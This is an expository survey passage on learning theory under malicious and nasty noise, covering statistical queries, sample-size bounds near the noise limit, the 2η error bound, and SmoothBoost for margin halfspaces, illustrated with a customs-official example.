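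*Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries* (Aslam and Decatur, 1994) illustrates the model with conjunctions of plain attributes. For each attribute, the learner estimates the probability that a traveller lacks it and is a smuggler, and keeps the attribute if the estimate is at most ε/(2d). This rule is very close to Valiant's counting rule and tolerates a noise rate of the same order, ε/d. However, it is wasteful with data, because estimating a probability to within α takes on the order of 1/α² examples. With α = ε/(2d), ten attributes and ε = 0.2, that is 10,000 examples before constants and logarithms.

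Most of that precision is unnecessary. If about half of all travellers are smugglers who lack a certain attribute, the learner should drop that attribute whether the exact figure is 49 or 51 percent. Aslam and Decatur therefore let the learner specify a relative error μ and a threshold θ. If the true probability is below θ, the answer may be "small". Otherwise, the answer must be within a factor of 1 ± μ of the truth. This takes on the order of 1/(μ²θ) examples. For conjunctions, μ = 1/2 and θ = ε/d are enough, which reduces the 10,000 examples to 200.

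Under malicious noise, the simulation reserves half of the permitted error for chance variation in the clean examples and half for the adversary, and it tolerates a noise rate of order μθ. Aslam and Decatur show that any class learnable from statistical queries has a learner for which μ doesn't depend on ε and θ is proportional to ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Every such class can therefore be learned at a malicious noise rate proportional to ε with a sample size proportional to 1/ε, again up to logarithmic factors. This noise rate and sample size are nearly optimal as functions of ε, but the constants depend on the class and may worsen quickly as d grows. For general conjunctions, the theorem doesn't remove the factor of d.

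For conjunctions with at most k literals, the same approach does remove the dependence on d. Aslam and Decatur's learner first discards every literal that would reject too many positive examples. It then greedily picks literals to cover the negative examples. The target's k literals cover all the clean negative examples, so at every step some literal covers at least 1/k of those that remain. Estimates with constant relative error suffice to find one that covers at least 1/(2k). With k = 3 and ε = 0.2, 14 such steps reduce the uncovered share to less than ε/2. The tolerated noise rate is of order ε/(k · log(1/ε)), without the double logarithm in d that remained in Kearns and Li's version.

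Unlike the rerunning method, statistical queries do not convert PAC algorithms automatically. Aslam points out that someone has to examine each algorithm and rewrite it to use queries. This has worked for almost every known algorithm, but Kearns proved that it cannot work for parity functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn from statistical queries even without noise. Rerunning still works for parity functions because the ordinary algorithm needs only a noise-free batch of examples. For these functions, rerunning tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order (ε/d) · log(d/ε).

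## How many examples are needed near the limit

With unlimited computing time, empirical risk minimization copes with any malicious noise rate below ε/(1 + ε), provided the sample is large enough. How large it must be depends on the distance to that limit. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1996), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning Near the Information-Theoretic Bound*, call this distance Δ, so that

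η = ε/(1 + ε) − Δ.

They proved that learning any class of a given VC dimension takes at least on the order of

ε/Δ² + VC/Δ

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With clean data, Δ is ε/(1 + ε) and the expression is of order VC/ε, roughly what PAC learning costs anyway. As Δ shrinks, VC/Δ grows in proportion to 1/Δ, while ε/Δ² grows with its square. The bound applies only to deterministic hypotheses, since Cesa-Bianchi, Fischer and colleagues (1997) showed in *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypotheses for Learning with Noise* that about VC/ε examples are enough, even slightly above the limit, if the hypothesis may toss coins.

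### Two nearly equal counts

The cost of ε/Δ² already arises in the two-rule argument behind the limit, where travellers of kind u have probability ε and the adversary always shows u with the false label. The true label on u arrives at rate (1 − η)ε and the false one at rate η. Below the limit these rates differ by

(1 − η)ε − η = Δ(1 + ε),

so the true label is now slightly more common, and a large enough sample will reveal which one it is.

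This is the same problem as telling which way a coin is biased. Each record of u is a toss, and it carries the true label with probability about 1/2 + Δ/(4ε). If a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + β, heads lead tails by 2βn on average after n tosses, but chance shifts the lead by about √n. The bias becomes visible only when 2βn exceeds √n, which takes on the order of 1/β² tosses. Here β is about Δ/(4ε), so the official needs on the order of ε²/Δ² records of u. Only about a fraction 2ε of all records concern u, so the whole sample must contain on the order of ε/Δ² records.

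When ε = 0.1, the limit is 9.09 percent. If Δ is 0.01, the noise rate is 8.09 percent and about 53.2 percent of the records of u carry the true label. A sample of 6,000 then contains, on average, 551 true labels and 485 false ones for u. Chance typically moves this lead of 66 by about 32 in either direction, so a majority vote picks the wrong label about 2 percent of the time, which is the failure rate the official allows. If Δ is 0.001, only 50.3 percent of the labels on u are true, and the same reliability requires about 630,000 records. At a noise rate of 5 percent, 300 records are enough.

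Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, proved that no test can succeed with many fewer examples than a majority vote. They compared the information that a successful learner must have about the target with the information that one example carries. In the customs problem, a record of u with the label "smuggler" is (1 − η)ε/η times as likely under one rule as under the other, and the label "innocent" reverses the ratio. With Δ = 0.01 the ratio is only 1.14, and most of this weak evidence cancels out because the two labels are almost equally common. Measured by the logarithm of the ratio, the average evidence for the true rule is Δ(1 + ε) · ln((1 − η)ε/η) per record. A learner that succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ under either rule needs a total of at least (1 − 2δ) · ln((1 − δ)/δ), so the sample size must be at least this total divided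 by the average per record.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the figures are as follows.

| Noise rate | Δ | No learner succeeds with fewer than | A majority vote needs about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.09% | 0.01 | 2,660 records | 6,000 records |
| 8.99% | 0.001 | 279,000 records | 630,000 records |

So the majority vote is within a factor of about 2.3 of the best possible test, and getting ten times closer to the limit requires about a hundred times as much data with any method. The theorem covers every ε up to 1/2, every δ below 1/2 and every noise rate below the limit, even for a learner that knows D and exactly how the adversary behaves. The bound is weak far below the limit and zero for clean data.

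Near the limit, the information argument improves the ε/Δ² in the 1996 bound to (ε/Δ²) · ln(1/δ). The difference is modest in practice, since reducing δ from 0.02 to 0.0002 multiplies the minimum sample size by 2.3.

### Inputs that the learner has not seen yet

The two-rule problem has a single uncertain point. In richer classes, the learner has many uncertain points to label, and near the limit it must label nearly all of them correctly.

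Suppose the official now judges travellers by port of departure, and the true rule can be any list of guilty ports. This is the class of all subsets of a finite set. Its VC dimension is the number of ports, because every labelling of the ports is a possible rule. Suppose also that one busy port accounts for a fraction η/(1 − η) of all travellers. The adversary can then make the two labels for that port equally common, so the official's guess about it is wrong half the time. With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.001, a wrong guess gives an error of 9.88 percent, which leaves an allowance of 0.12 percent for all the other ports combined.

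Now suppose 10,000 small ports share 0.48 percent of the traffic, and the rest comes from a large port known to be innocent. No record of the small ports is corrupted, so one traveller from a small port is enough to determine that port's label. The official has to guess the labels of unseen ports, and half of those guesses will be wrong. To keep the error from small ports below 0.12 percent, the official must have seen about half of them, which takes about 1.6 million records.

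In general, the adversary's attack on one point uses up all but about Δ of the permitted error. The other points can then share a probability of a few times Δ, so each has a probability of order Δ/VC and takes on the order of VC/Δ examples to appear. The argument sets aside one point for the attack and one for the bulk of the distribution, so it needs a VC dimension of at least 3. VC/Δ is the larger of the two requirements only when the VC dimension exceeds roughly ε/Δ. With 100 small ports instead of 10,000, for example, it would be about 16,000 records, far fewer than the 279,000 that the busy port alone requires.

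### Why minimum disagreement wastes examples

Empirical risk minimization, or minimum disagreement as the papers from the 1990s call it, reaches the limit eventually but may need far more data than the lower bound suggests. The 1996 paper shows that it needs at least on the order of

VC · ε/Δ²

examples when Δ = o(ε), meaning that Δ becomes negligible compared with ε. In this regime, for any class of large enough VC dimension, there are distributions on which some other learner needs less data. If Δ is instead a fixed share of ε, say because the noise rate is half the limit, VC · ε/Δ² and VC/Δ are both of order VC/ε and the difference disappears.

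For the ports, minimum disagreement means taking a separate majority vote at each port. Let 1,000 small ports share 20 percent of the traffic and one large port handle the rest, with ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01 as before. In a sample of 100,000 records, each small port has 18.4 clean records on average, and the adversary controls about 8,090 records. To push the official's error up to 10 percent, the adversary has to outvote the clean records at 500 small ports. At 500 typical ports, it would need more than 9,190 corrupted records, which it doesn't have.

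But an adversary that can see the whole sample can target the ports with the fewest clean records instead of typical ones. By chance, some ports have 25 clean records and others 12. The 500 with the fewest have about 15 each, or 7,500 together, so about 8,000 corrupted records give the false label a majority of one at each of these ports, and the official gets all 500 wrong.

The adversary's saving comes from chance variation, so it depends on the VC dimension. In a sample of m, the number of clean records at a port typically varies by about √(εm/VC). By picking the ports that chance has left short, the adversary saves about √(εm · VC) records in total over half the ports. It controls about Δm fewer records than it would need at typical ports, and the saving covers this shortage as long as m is below about VC · ε/Δ². With a single contested point, the adversary has no choice of target, and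 the number of examples needed falls back to ε/Δ².

The attack depends on the adversary seeing clean examples that arrive later. Gentile and Helmbold note that this foresight seems to matter only in lower bounds for special kinds of learner, such as those that minimize disagreements. The ε/Δ² bound doesn't need foresight, because its adversary shows the same false record every time.

Minimum disagreement fails because it treats a majority of 16 to 15 as just as decisive as one of 18 to 0. The true list of ports disagrees with only about 500 more of the 100,000 records than the official's list does, and a huge number of other lists fit almost as well. Most of these are much more accurate than the list with the fewest disagreements, because they agree with the adversary at only some of the contested ports.

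### Tossing a coin at contested points

The 1996 paper's remedy is RMD, an algorithm for the class of all subsets. It gives a point its majority label when the majority is clear. When many points of similar frequency have nearly balanced labels, it ignores the slight majorities and labels each of these points by tossing a fair coin. It tosses the coins once, while building the hypothesis, so the hypothesis is still deterministic and consists of a fixed list of ports.

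On the sample above, coin flips give the correct label for about 250 of the 500 contested ports. The other 500 small ports have no corrupted records, and the official labels them correctly. The error is therefore about 5 percent rather than 10, and with so many coin flips it is very unlikely to differ much from that.

Tossing a coin would work badly if the adversary concentrated on one busy port with a tenth of the traffic, because a single toss is wrong half the time. RMD therefore takes the majority vote when only a few points of similar frequency are contested. A sample of order ε/Δ² makes these votes reliable enough, because the adversary gains little from choosing its targets among so few points.

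On the order of VC/Δ further examples are enough to handle everything else. Ports with probability below Δ/(3 · VC) are too rare to matter, because mislabelling all of them adds less than Δ/3 to the error. Any port above that threshold turns up often enough in a sample of order VC/Δ, up to logarithmic factors, for the official to estimate its traffic roughly. A rough estimate is enough wherever the adversary must use more corrupted records than the number of clean records it causes the official to mislabel, which is the case at most ports. Call a majority clear if it is larger than three to two, and call a port contested if neither label has a clear majority. To create a clear majority for the false label, the adversary needs at least three corrupted records for every two clean ones. To make a port contested, it needs at least two for every three clean ones, and if the official then flips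 a coin, it mislabels only half of that port's traffic on average. In both cases, the official's loss is at most about three quarters of the number of corrupted records, which leaves room for moderate errors in the counts. The adversary can cause a loss equal to the number of corrupted records only at the few contested ports decided by majority.

RMD thus matches the lower bound for this class up to logarithmic factors, so that bound can't be improved by more than such factors unless it is restricted to other classes. For 1,000 ports, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.001, the formulas give 1.1 million examples for RMD and 100 million for minimum disagreement, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. RMD is also fast because it only counts records and tosses coins.

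Its method relies on being able to label each point separately. A learner for halfspaces can't toss a coin at each contested point, because the resulting labels would rarely fit a hyperplane. The 1997 paper extends the saving to one class with more structure, unions of a fixed number of intervals on a line, for which a deterministic learner again needs far fewer examples than minimum disagreement. For general classes, minimum disagreement remains the standard method, and a sample of order VC · ε/Δ² also suffices for it, up to logarithmic factors.

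No later work appears to have raised the lower bound for deterministic hypotheses beyond Gentile and Helmbold's factor of ln(1/δ). More recent work on sample size under malicious noise has addressed other problems. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, studies how the sample size grows with the number of dimensions, and Blanc's new sample bounds apply to randomized hypotheses.

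Gentile and Helmbold suspected that the lower bound of VC/Δ could be raised as well. They showed that learning halfspaces, axis-parallel boxes and unions of intervals under random classification noise at a constant rate requires on the order of (VC/ε) · log(1/ε) examples, a logarithmic factor more than earlier lower bounds. They expected the same idea to yield a similar gain for malicious noise but left this open.

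## Nasty noise and the adversary that sees the whole sample

Under malicious noise, the adversary controls a random subset of the examples. In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) let the adversary choose which examples to control. This raises the smallest error that a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee from η/(1 − η) to 2η, nearly double when η is small.

### Choosing what to corrupt

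When the learner asks for m examples, the adversary first draws m points from D and labels them with the target. It sees all of them and also knows the target, D and the learning algorithm. It then replaces some examples of its choice with arbitrary ones, and the learner receives the result. The only restriction is that the number of replaced examples must follow the binomial distribution with parameters m and η. The journal version (2002) keeps this definition.

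With 1,000 examples and η = 0.05, the adversary replaces 50 on average and usually between 36 and 64. Blanc and colleagues point out that the number may depend on the sample. The adversary can replace more examples when the sample contains good targets and fewer otherwise, as long as the count is binomial overall.

A simpler variant, fixed-rate nasty noise, lets the adversary corrupt a fixed number of examples, ηm. This makes little difference in large samples, because the binomial number allowed in the original model is then close to ηm. Blanc and colleagues prove that a learner for the fixed-rate variant can be converted into one for the original model. Later papers also call nasty noise strong contamination or bounded contamination.

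Malicious noise is a special case of nasty noise. A nasty adversary can toss a coin for each example, replace only those for which the coin lands heads, and ignore later examples when it chooses each replacement. The number of replaced examples is then binomial, and the sample is exactly what a malicious adversary would produce. A learner that tolerates nasty noise at some rate therefore tolerates malicious noise at the same rate, and every impossibility result for malicious noise also holds for nasty noise. For efficient learners, the converse nearly holds if they must handle every distribution, but it can fail badly when D is fixed.

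### Deleting evidence

A malicious adversary also overwrites clean examples, but coin tosses determine which ones. The surviving clean examples are still a random sample from D, so the adversary has in effect only added false examples to a slightly smaller clean sample. A nasty adversary, by contrast, can delete the examples most informative to the learner.

Suppose 3 percent of travellers arrive on a night ferry, and the official can learn whether they are smugglers only from their records. A sample of 1,000 records contains about 30 of them. At a noise rate of 5 percent, a malicious adversary can overwrite one or two of the 30. It can add false records about the ferry, but it can't hide the remaining true ones. A nasty adversary can replace all 30 with truthful records of ordinary travellers. The official then receives no false records, but also no records of the ferry.

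This power undermines Kearns and Li's method of rerunning a learner until it gets a clean batch. The official can still shuffle the records and find some batches without a corrupted one, but those batches contain only records that the adversary chose to leave in place. They are therefore no longer random samples of travellers, and in the example they never include the ferry.

Seeing the whole sample also lets the adversary coordinate its corruptions. The usual way to reduce δ, with repeated runs and a final test, needs independent portions of data. A nasty adversary sees all the portions, including the test data, so its changes to one can depend on the others. Blanc and colleagues give an example in which the usual method fails for this reason, but they also found a more careful procedure that works.

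### Why the error cannot fall below 2η

The lower bound again uses the rules "nervous" and "carrying a camera", one of which is the true rule. They disagree about u, a nervous traveller without a camera, and agree about x, a calm traveller without a camera. This time D gives u probability 2η and x probability 1 − 2η.

The adversary leaves every record of x alone. For each record of u, it tosses a fair coin and reverses the label if the coin lands heads. Each example in the sample is then corrupted with probability 2η · 1/2 = η, independently of the others, so the number of corruptions is binomial, as the model requires. Whichever rule is true, the official receives

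- "x, innocent" with probability 1 − 2η,
- "u, smuggler" with probability η,
- "u, innocent" with probability η.

The learner again cannot distinguish the two cases. Any deterministic hypothesis mislabels u under one of the two rules and has error 2η under that rule, so no learner can guarantee an error below 2η with a failure probability below 1/2. Bshouty and colleagues proved this for every non-trivial concept class, meaning one that contains two rules that disagree on one point and agree on another.

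With 1,000 examples and η = 0.05, u has probability 0.1 and appears about 100 times. The nasty adversary reverses about 50 of these labels, leaving about 50 records of u labelled "smuggler" and 50 labelled "innocent". A malicious adversary would leave about 95 true records of u and could add only 50 false ones, so a majority vote would still find the right label. To balance the labels, it needs a rarer kind of traveller, with probability η/(1 − η).

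The table shows the average counts when each adversary faces the most common u that it can make ambiguous.

| In 1,000 examples at η = 0.05 | Malicious noise | Nasty noise |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of u under D | 5.3% | 10% |
| Received records of u with the true label | 50 | 50 |
| Received records of u with the false label | 50 | 50 |
| Received records of x | 900 | 900 |
| Error if the official picks the wrong label | 5.3% | 10% |

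The official receives the same data in both cases. Malicious noise adds false records to the true ones, which makes u look more common than it is. Nasty noise replaces true records with false ones, so each corruption removes a record with the correct label and adds one with the wrong label. Under nasty noise, even an official who knows D has no reason for suspicion, because u appears exactly as often as it should.

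Deletion alone would be less effective here. The adversary could remove every record of u and leave the official to guess its label, but only if u has probability at most about η. If the adversary instead reverses half of u's labels, the official still has to guess, and u can be twice as common.

At a noise rate η of 20 percent, the minimum error is 40 percent under nasty noise and 25 percent under malicious noise. At a nasty noise rate of 25 percent, the guarantee is no better than guessing. Reaching 90 percent accuracy requires a nasty noise rate below 5 percent. These limits apply to deterministic hypotheses, but Blanc proves that a randomized hypothesis can achieve an error below 2η.

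### Why minimum disagreement reaches 2η

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) matches this lower bound. In the earlier example of 1,000 records, 50 of them corrupted, the true rule disagrees only with corrupted records. It therefore has at most 50 disagreements, and the rule ERM picks has no more than that.

In the worst case, the chosen rule agrees with every corrupted record, and all of its 50 disagreements are with clean records that survived. It may also be wrong about the 50 clean records that the adversary removed, which the official never saw. It would then make 100 mistakes on the original clean sample, an error of 10 percent, or 2η. The wrong rule in the two-rule argument makes this many mistakes because it contradicts both the 50 true records of u that remain and the original labels of the 50 that the adversary reversed.

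Under malicious noise, the removed records are chosen at random, so they need no separate count. The 5.3 percent in the table is the share of mistakes among the remaining records, 50 out of 950.

To guarantee an error of at most 2η + ξ on future travellers, where ξ is the excess error, the sample must be large enough to meet two conditions. First, the number of examples the adversary can change must stay close to its average, say below a fraction η + ξ/4 of the sample. The chosen rule's error on the original clean sample is then at most 2η + ξ/2. Second, every rule's error on the clean sample must be within ξ/2 of its error under D. This follows from ordinary VC theory, because the clean sample is drawn from D before the adversary changes it. The chosen rule's error under D is then at most 2η + ξ.

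Bshouty and colleagues proved that polynomially many examples are enough for any class of finite VC dimension and any error above 2η. Explicit bounds appear in a preprint by Zhao (2025), *Contrastive Learning with Nasty Noise*, which concerns learning which of two items is more similar to a third. The relevant arguments depend only on the VC dimension of the class. In the notation used here (Zhao writes Δ for ξ), ERM succeeds with on the order of

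(VC + log(1/δ))/ξ²

examples, and every learner with deterministic hypotheses needs at least on the order of

η/ξ² + VC/ξ.

The lower bound holds for small ξ and δ and a VC dimension of at least 3. Both terms arise in the same way as near the malicious-noise limit. The first comes from a disputed point u that is slightly too common for the adversary to balance its true and false labels. Suppose η = 0.05, ξ = 0.01, and u has probability 0.11. The adversary can reverse the labels on 5 percent of the sample, so records of u with the true label make up 6 percent of the sample and those with the false label make up 5 percent. A majority vote needs about 4,600 records to pick the true label 98 percent of the time. The second term, VC/ξ, comes from rare points that the learner may not have seen, like the small ports.

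For VC = 11, η = 0.05 and ξ = 0.01, ignoring constants and the term in δ, the lower bound is 1,600 examples and the upper bound is 110,000. Much of this gap comes from the proof rather than from ERM. With a finer convergence bound that Blanc uses, the same argument needs only on the order of VC · η/ξ² examples when ξ is below η, up to logarithmic factors. This reduces the upper bound in the example to 5,500. The formula has the same form as the sample size for minimum disagreement near the malicious-noise limit.

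### Corrupting only the labels

Under nasty classification noise, the adversary still sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to corrupt, but it can change only their labels. The number it corrupts again follows a binomial distribution. In the customs example, it can falsify whether a traveller was a smuggler, but it can't invent a traveller or remove the night ferry from the records.

This restriction doesn't lower the minimum error for deterministic hypotheses. The adversary in the two-rule argument only reverses labels, so the bound of 2η still applies, and ERM attains it. The restriction can help an algorithm that relies on knowing D, because the points in its sample still come from D.

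Nasty classification noise is close to agnostic noise, but its adversary can see the sample first and exploit its chance features, while an agnostic adversary must decide how to label each kind of point before the sample is drawn. This advantage is limited. Blanc cites a 2025 result by Blanc and Valiant that the two models are equivalent up to polynomial factors in sample size and running time.

### Efficient learners for combinations of simple rules

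ERM is often too slow to run, but Bshouty and colleagues also showed that efficient algorithms can learn a fairly wide family of classes under nasty noise. They built on *A New Composition Theorem for Learning Algorithms* (Bshouty, 1998), which proved a composition theorem for clean data and malicious noise.

The theorem applies to a class of simple rules that has an efficient learner whose hypotheses come from a class of constant VC dimension. It provides a learner for all rules of the form f(g₁, ..., gₖ), where the g's are simple rules and f is any Boolean function of their k answers. The new learner's running time is polynomial in k and in the running time of the original learner.

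For example, suppose the official records two numbers for each traveller, the weight of their luggage and the length of their stay. Each traveller is then a point in the plane, and a simple rule is a halfplane, one side of a straight line. The target flags the travellers in some of the regions formed by k unknown lines. Trying every combination of k candidate lines would take time exponential in k.

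One procedure avoids this search and works under nasty noise. The official picks s of the received records at random and ignores their labels. If no three of the points lie on one line, a straight line can separate them into two groups in only s(s − 1)/2 ways, and the official draws one line for each. For 20 points this gives 190 lines, which cut the plane into at most 18,146 cells. The hypothesis then gives each cell the majority label of all the received records in it, as in Kearns and Li's algorithm for symmetric functions.

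This works because each of the target's k lines has a stand-in among the drawn lines that separates the s chosen points in the same way (if all the points are on one side of the target's line, a line far from the data will do). If the two lines disagreed on more than a fraction ξ/k of the received records, a large enough random choice of s records would very probably have included one of those records, and the lines would have separated the chosen points differently. An s of order k/ξ, up to logarithmic factors, makes this reliable for every possible line at once. The adversary can't interfere with this step, because this step compares lines only on the records the official received, whether they are clean or not.

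Replacing all k lines by their stand-ins therefore changes the target's labels on at most a fraction ξ of the received records. The altered target is constant on each cell and disagrees with at most about a fraction η + ξ of the received labels. Majority voting finds the rule with the fewest disagreements among all rules that are constant on each cell, so its rule has no more disagreements than the altered target. The argument for ERM then gives an error of 2η plus a small multiple of ξ, provided the sample is large compared with the number of cells.

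The number of cells grows roughly like s⁴, whatever the value of k, so the procedure takes polynomial time. It is hardly practical, though, because 100 chosen points produce 4,950 lines and up to about 12 million cells.

The main application of Bshouty's theorem is to geometric objects bounded by a given number of algebraic surfaces of constant degree, such as hyperplanes and spheres, in a space of constant dimension. Under malicious noise, the learners it gives for these classes achieve an error as close as desired to η/(1 − η), the optimum for deterministic hypotheses. An efficient learner can thus match the error of one with unlimited computing time. No efficient learner is known to do this for conjunctions of d attributes.

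Bshouty also proved that the theorem can't be extended to simple rules whose VC dimension grows. For example, at the original customs post, rules that check a single attribute have a VC dimension of only about log₂ d and are easy to learn. But an arbitrary Boolean function of all d attributes can label the 2^d possible kinds of traveller in any way, so even with clean data the official would have to see a large share of those kinds before predicting the rest.

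## Boosting under malicious noise

Boosting builds an accurate hypothesis out of many inaccurate ones. It starts from a weak learner, an algorithm whose hypotheses have error at most 1/2 − τ, where the advantage τ may be small. At the customs post, a weak learner might return the rule "nervous travellers are smugglers", which has an advantage of 0.1 if it is right 60 percent of the time. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked in the late 1980s whether every class with an efficient weak learner also has an efficient accurate one, and Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it does.

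The general limit on the malicious noise rate, ε/(1 + ε), rises with the permitted error ε, from about 9 percent at ε = 0.1 to nearly 29 percent at ε = 0.4. If boosting preserves enough of a weak learner's noise tolerance, we only need to design an algorithm that does slightly better than guessing under noise. *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) showed that this approach works as long as the boosting algorithm never puts too much weight on a single example.

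### How AdaBoost magnifies corrupted examples

A boosting algorithm of this kind works on a fixed sample and keeps a weight for each record. In each round, it runs the weak learner on the weighted sample, then raises the relative weight of the records that the new hypothesis got wrong, so the next hypothesis has to do better on them. After enough rounds, it outputs a majority vote of all the hypotheses, possibly weighted. Because the weights keep changing, the weak learner has to succeed on many distributions, not just the original one.

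AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Schapire published in 1997, is the best-known algorithm of this type. If a hypothesis has a weighted error of 0.4, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of every record it classified correctly by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The weight of each misclassified record thus grows by a factor of 1.5 relative to the weights of the others.

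On clean data this is efficient, because the heavy records are the difficult ones. But a corrupted record can also look difficult, since rules that resemble the target tend to get it wrong. Suppose 0.2 percent of the records are corrupted and every hypothesis misclassifies them, while a typical clean record is misclassified by 8 of the first 20 hypotheses. After 20 rounds, a corrupted record is about 130 (1.5¹²) times as heavy as a typical clean one, and the corrupted records hold about 21 percent of the total weight. If this continued, their share would soon exceed 40 percent, and the weak learner could keep its error at 0.4 only by agreeing with some of them.

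Servedio points to indirect experimental evidence for this explanation. AdaBoost often performs poorly on noisy data, and Thomas Dietterich suggested in 2000 that this happens because it tends to put a great deal of weight on a few noisy examples.

### SmoothBoost

Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, limits the weight of every record. It takes as input the weak learner's advantage τ and the fraction κ of the sample that the final vote may misclassify. It uses a threshold θ = τ/(2 + τ) and proceeds as follows.

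1. Give every record a weight of 1 and a score of 0.
2. Divide the weights by their total to get a distribution, and run the weak learner on it.
3. Add 1 − θ to the score of each record that the new hypothesis classifies correctly, and subtract 1 + θ from the score of each record that it gets wrong.
4. Give every record with a negative score a weight of 1, and every other record, with score N, a weight of (1 − τ)^(N/2).
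5. If the average weight is below κ, stop and output the majority vote of all the hypotheses. Otherwise, return to step 2.

A record gradually loses weight if the hypotheses keep getting it right, but its weight never rises above the starting value of 1, even if they keep getting it wrong. With τ = 0.1, the false records in the example above still have weight 1 after 20 rounds, and a clean record that 8 of the 20 hypotheses got wrong has weight 0.85. Each false record therefore weighs about 1.2 times as much as the clean one, compared with 130 times under AdaBoost.

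Part of this difference comes from SmoothBoost's smaller steps, but it also has a firm upper limit. In a sample of m records, the total weight is at least κm in every round, because the algorithm would otherwise have stopped. No record has a weight above 1, so after division by the total, its share is at most

1/(κm).

In a sample of m examples, the uniform distribution gives each example weight 1/m. SmoothBoost never gives an example more than 1/κ times that weight. Distributions with such a cap are called smooth.

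The stopping rule also guarantees the accuracy of the final vote. If the vote gets a record wrong, or right by too narrow a margin, the record's final score is zero or less and its weight is 1. The total weight has fallen below κm, so there are fewer than κm such records.

To bound the number of rounds, Servedio adds up, over all rounds and records, the weight of each correct classification minus the weight of each mistake. The weak learner's advantage makes this sum at least 2τ times the total weight, summed over the rounds. But no record can contribute much, because its weight shrinks geometrically as hypotheses keep getting it right. Apart from τ times its own summed weight, each record adds less than 2/(τ√(1 − τ)). Together these facts imply that τ times the summed weight is below 2m/(τ√(1 − τ)). Since every round has a total weight of at least κm, the number of rounds T satisfies

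T < 2/(κτ²√(1 − τ)).

For κ = τ = 0.1, this is about 2,100 rounds. AdaBoost is faster, with a number of rounds of order log(1/κ)/τ².

Others had capped weights before 2003. Russell Impagliazzo had used a similar construction in complexity theory, and Carlos Domingo and Osamu Watanabe's MadaBoost algorithm also kept weights below 1 and needed about as many rounds as SmoothBoost. Servedio's analysis added two properties that his application to halfspaces requires. The weak hypotheses may output any number between −1 and 1, and the final vote is correct by a clear margin on most of the sample.

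### How much weight corrupted examples can carry

If the adversary has corrupted a fraction η of the sample, there are ηm corrupted records, and each holds at most 1/(κm) of the weight. Their combined share is therefore at most

ηm · 1/(κm) = η/κ

in every round, whatever the adversary put in them.

Suppose ε = 0.1, η = 0.002 and the sample has 10,000 records, of which 20 are corrupted on average. With κ = ε, no record can have more than 10 times its uniform share, or one thousandth of the total weight, so the 20 corrupted records hold at most 2 percent. But κ has to be somewhat smaller than ε, because it limits mistakes on the received sample, and the error on future travellers will be a little higher. Servedio sets κ = ε/4 for halfspaces, which raises the cap to 40 times the uniform share and lets the corrupted records hold up to 8 percent of the weight. A weak learner that can tolerate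 slightly more than 8 percent noise, to allow for chance, is then good enough for every round.

For the weak learner, this is ordinary malicious noise. If the boosting algorithm draws records at random according to the current weights, each draw is corrupted with probability at most η/κ and is otherwise a correctly labelled record from a reweighted version of the clean sample. A distribution-free weak learner can handle any such reweighting.

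In their comparison of malicious and nasty noise, Blanc and colleagues state a general result implicit in Servedio's analysis. An efficient weak learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate η₀ yields an efficient learner with error ε that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order η₀ε. They extend this result to a final learner that faces nasty noise. If η₀ is constant, the tolerated rate is proportional to ε, which is the best possible order.

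The difficulty therefore lies in weak learning, and for some classes it is considerable. Under the same complexity assumption as before, Feldman and colleagues' hardness result for conjunctions applies even to weak learners with a constant advantage.

Servedio also proved that no boosting algorithm can guarantee a much lower cap. His proof uses the two rules from the general limit on malicious noise, "nervous" and "carrying a camera". Suppose some algorithm guaranteed a cap 64 times lower than SmoothBoost's. At a noise rate of 2ε, a large enough sample of m records very probably contains at most 4εm corrupted ones. With κ = ε/4, these would hold at most a quarter of the weight. A simple weak learner for the two rules can tolerate that much corruption, so boosting it would give error ε at a noise rate of 2ε. That rate exceeds the general limit, so no such algorithm exists.

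### A weak learner for halfspaces

Servedio's main application is to halfspaces whose clean examples lie away from the boundary. After scaling, every point has length at most 1. The target labels a point x by the sign of u · x, where u is an unknown unit vector, and every clean point satisfies |u · x| ≥ γ, where γ is the margin.

The weak learner multiplies each point by its label, +1 or −1, which moves all the clean points to the same side of the boundary. It then takes the weighted average z of the results and predicts with h(x) = (z · x)/‖z‖, a number between −1 and 1.

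Each clean point, once multiplied by its label, extends at least γ in the direction of u. A corrupted point can extend at most 1 in the opposite direction. If the corrupted points hold a share s of the weight, then

z · u ≥ (1 − s)γ − s,

which is at least γ/2 when s ≤ γ/4. The length of z is at least z · u, so it is also at least γ/2. This length equals the weighted average of label times prediction, and the advantage is half of that average. The weak learner therefore has an advantage of at least γ/4 as long as corrupted points hold no more than γ/4 of the weight.

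SmoothBoost keeps their share below η/κ, so with κ = ε/4 it is enough that η ≤ εγ/16. Servedio halves this to allow for chance variation in the number of corrupted examples, which gives

η ≤ εγ/32.

The factor γ appears because one corrupted point at full length can cancel the contribution of about 1/γ clean points near the boundary. For ε = γ = 0.1, the guarantee holds only if at most about one example in 3,200 is corrupted. At the earlier noise rate of 0.2 percent, it requires a margin of at least 0.64, which few datasets would have.

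An average of linear functions is linear, so the final hypothesis is a single halfspace. It classifies most of the clean sample with a margin of about γ/8, which makes it likely to be accurate on new data. The required sample size is of order 1/(εγ)², up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions d. Finding the halfspace may take more than a hundred thousand rounds when ε = γ = 0.1.

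For halfspaces with a margin, SmoothBoost did not improve on the noise rate of older methods. The Perceptron, a 1950s algorithm that reads examples one at a time and adjusts its halfspace after each mistake, can be converted into a PAC learner with essentially the same noise rate and sample size as SmoothBoost. Servedio had matched the Perceptron's sample size on clean data in 2000 by running AdaBoost with the same weak learner as SmoothBoost, but that version did not appear to withstand malicious noise. Later algorithms for this problem tolerate higher rates than εγ.

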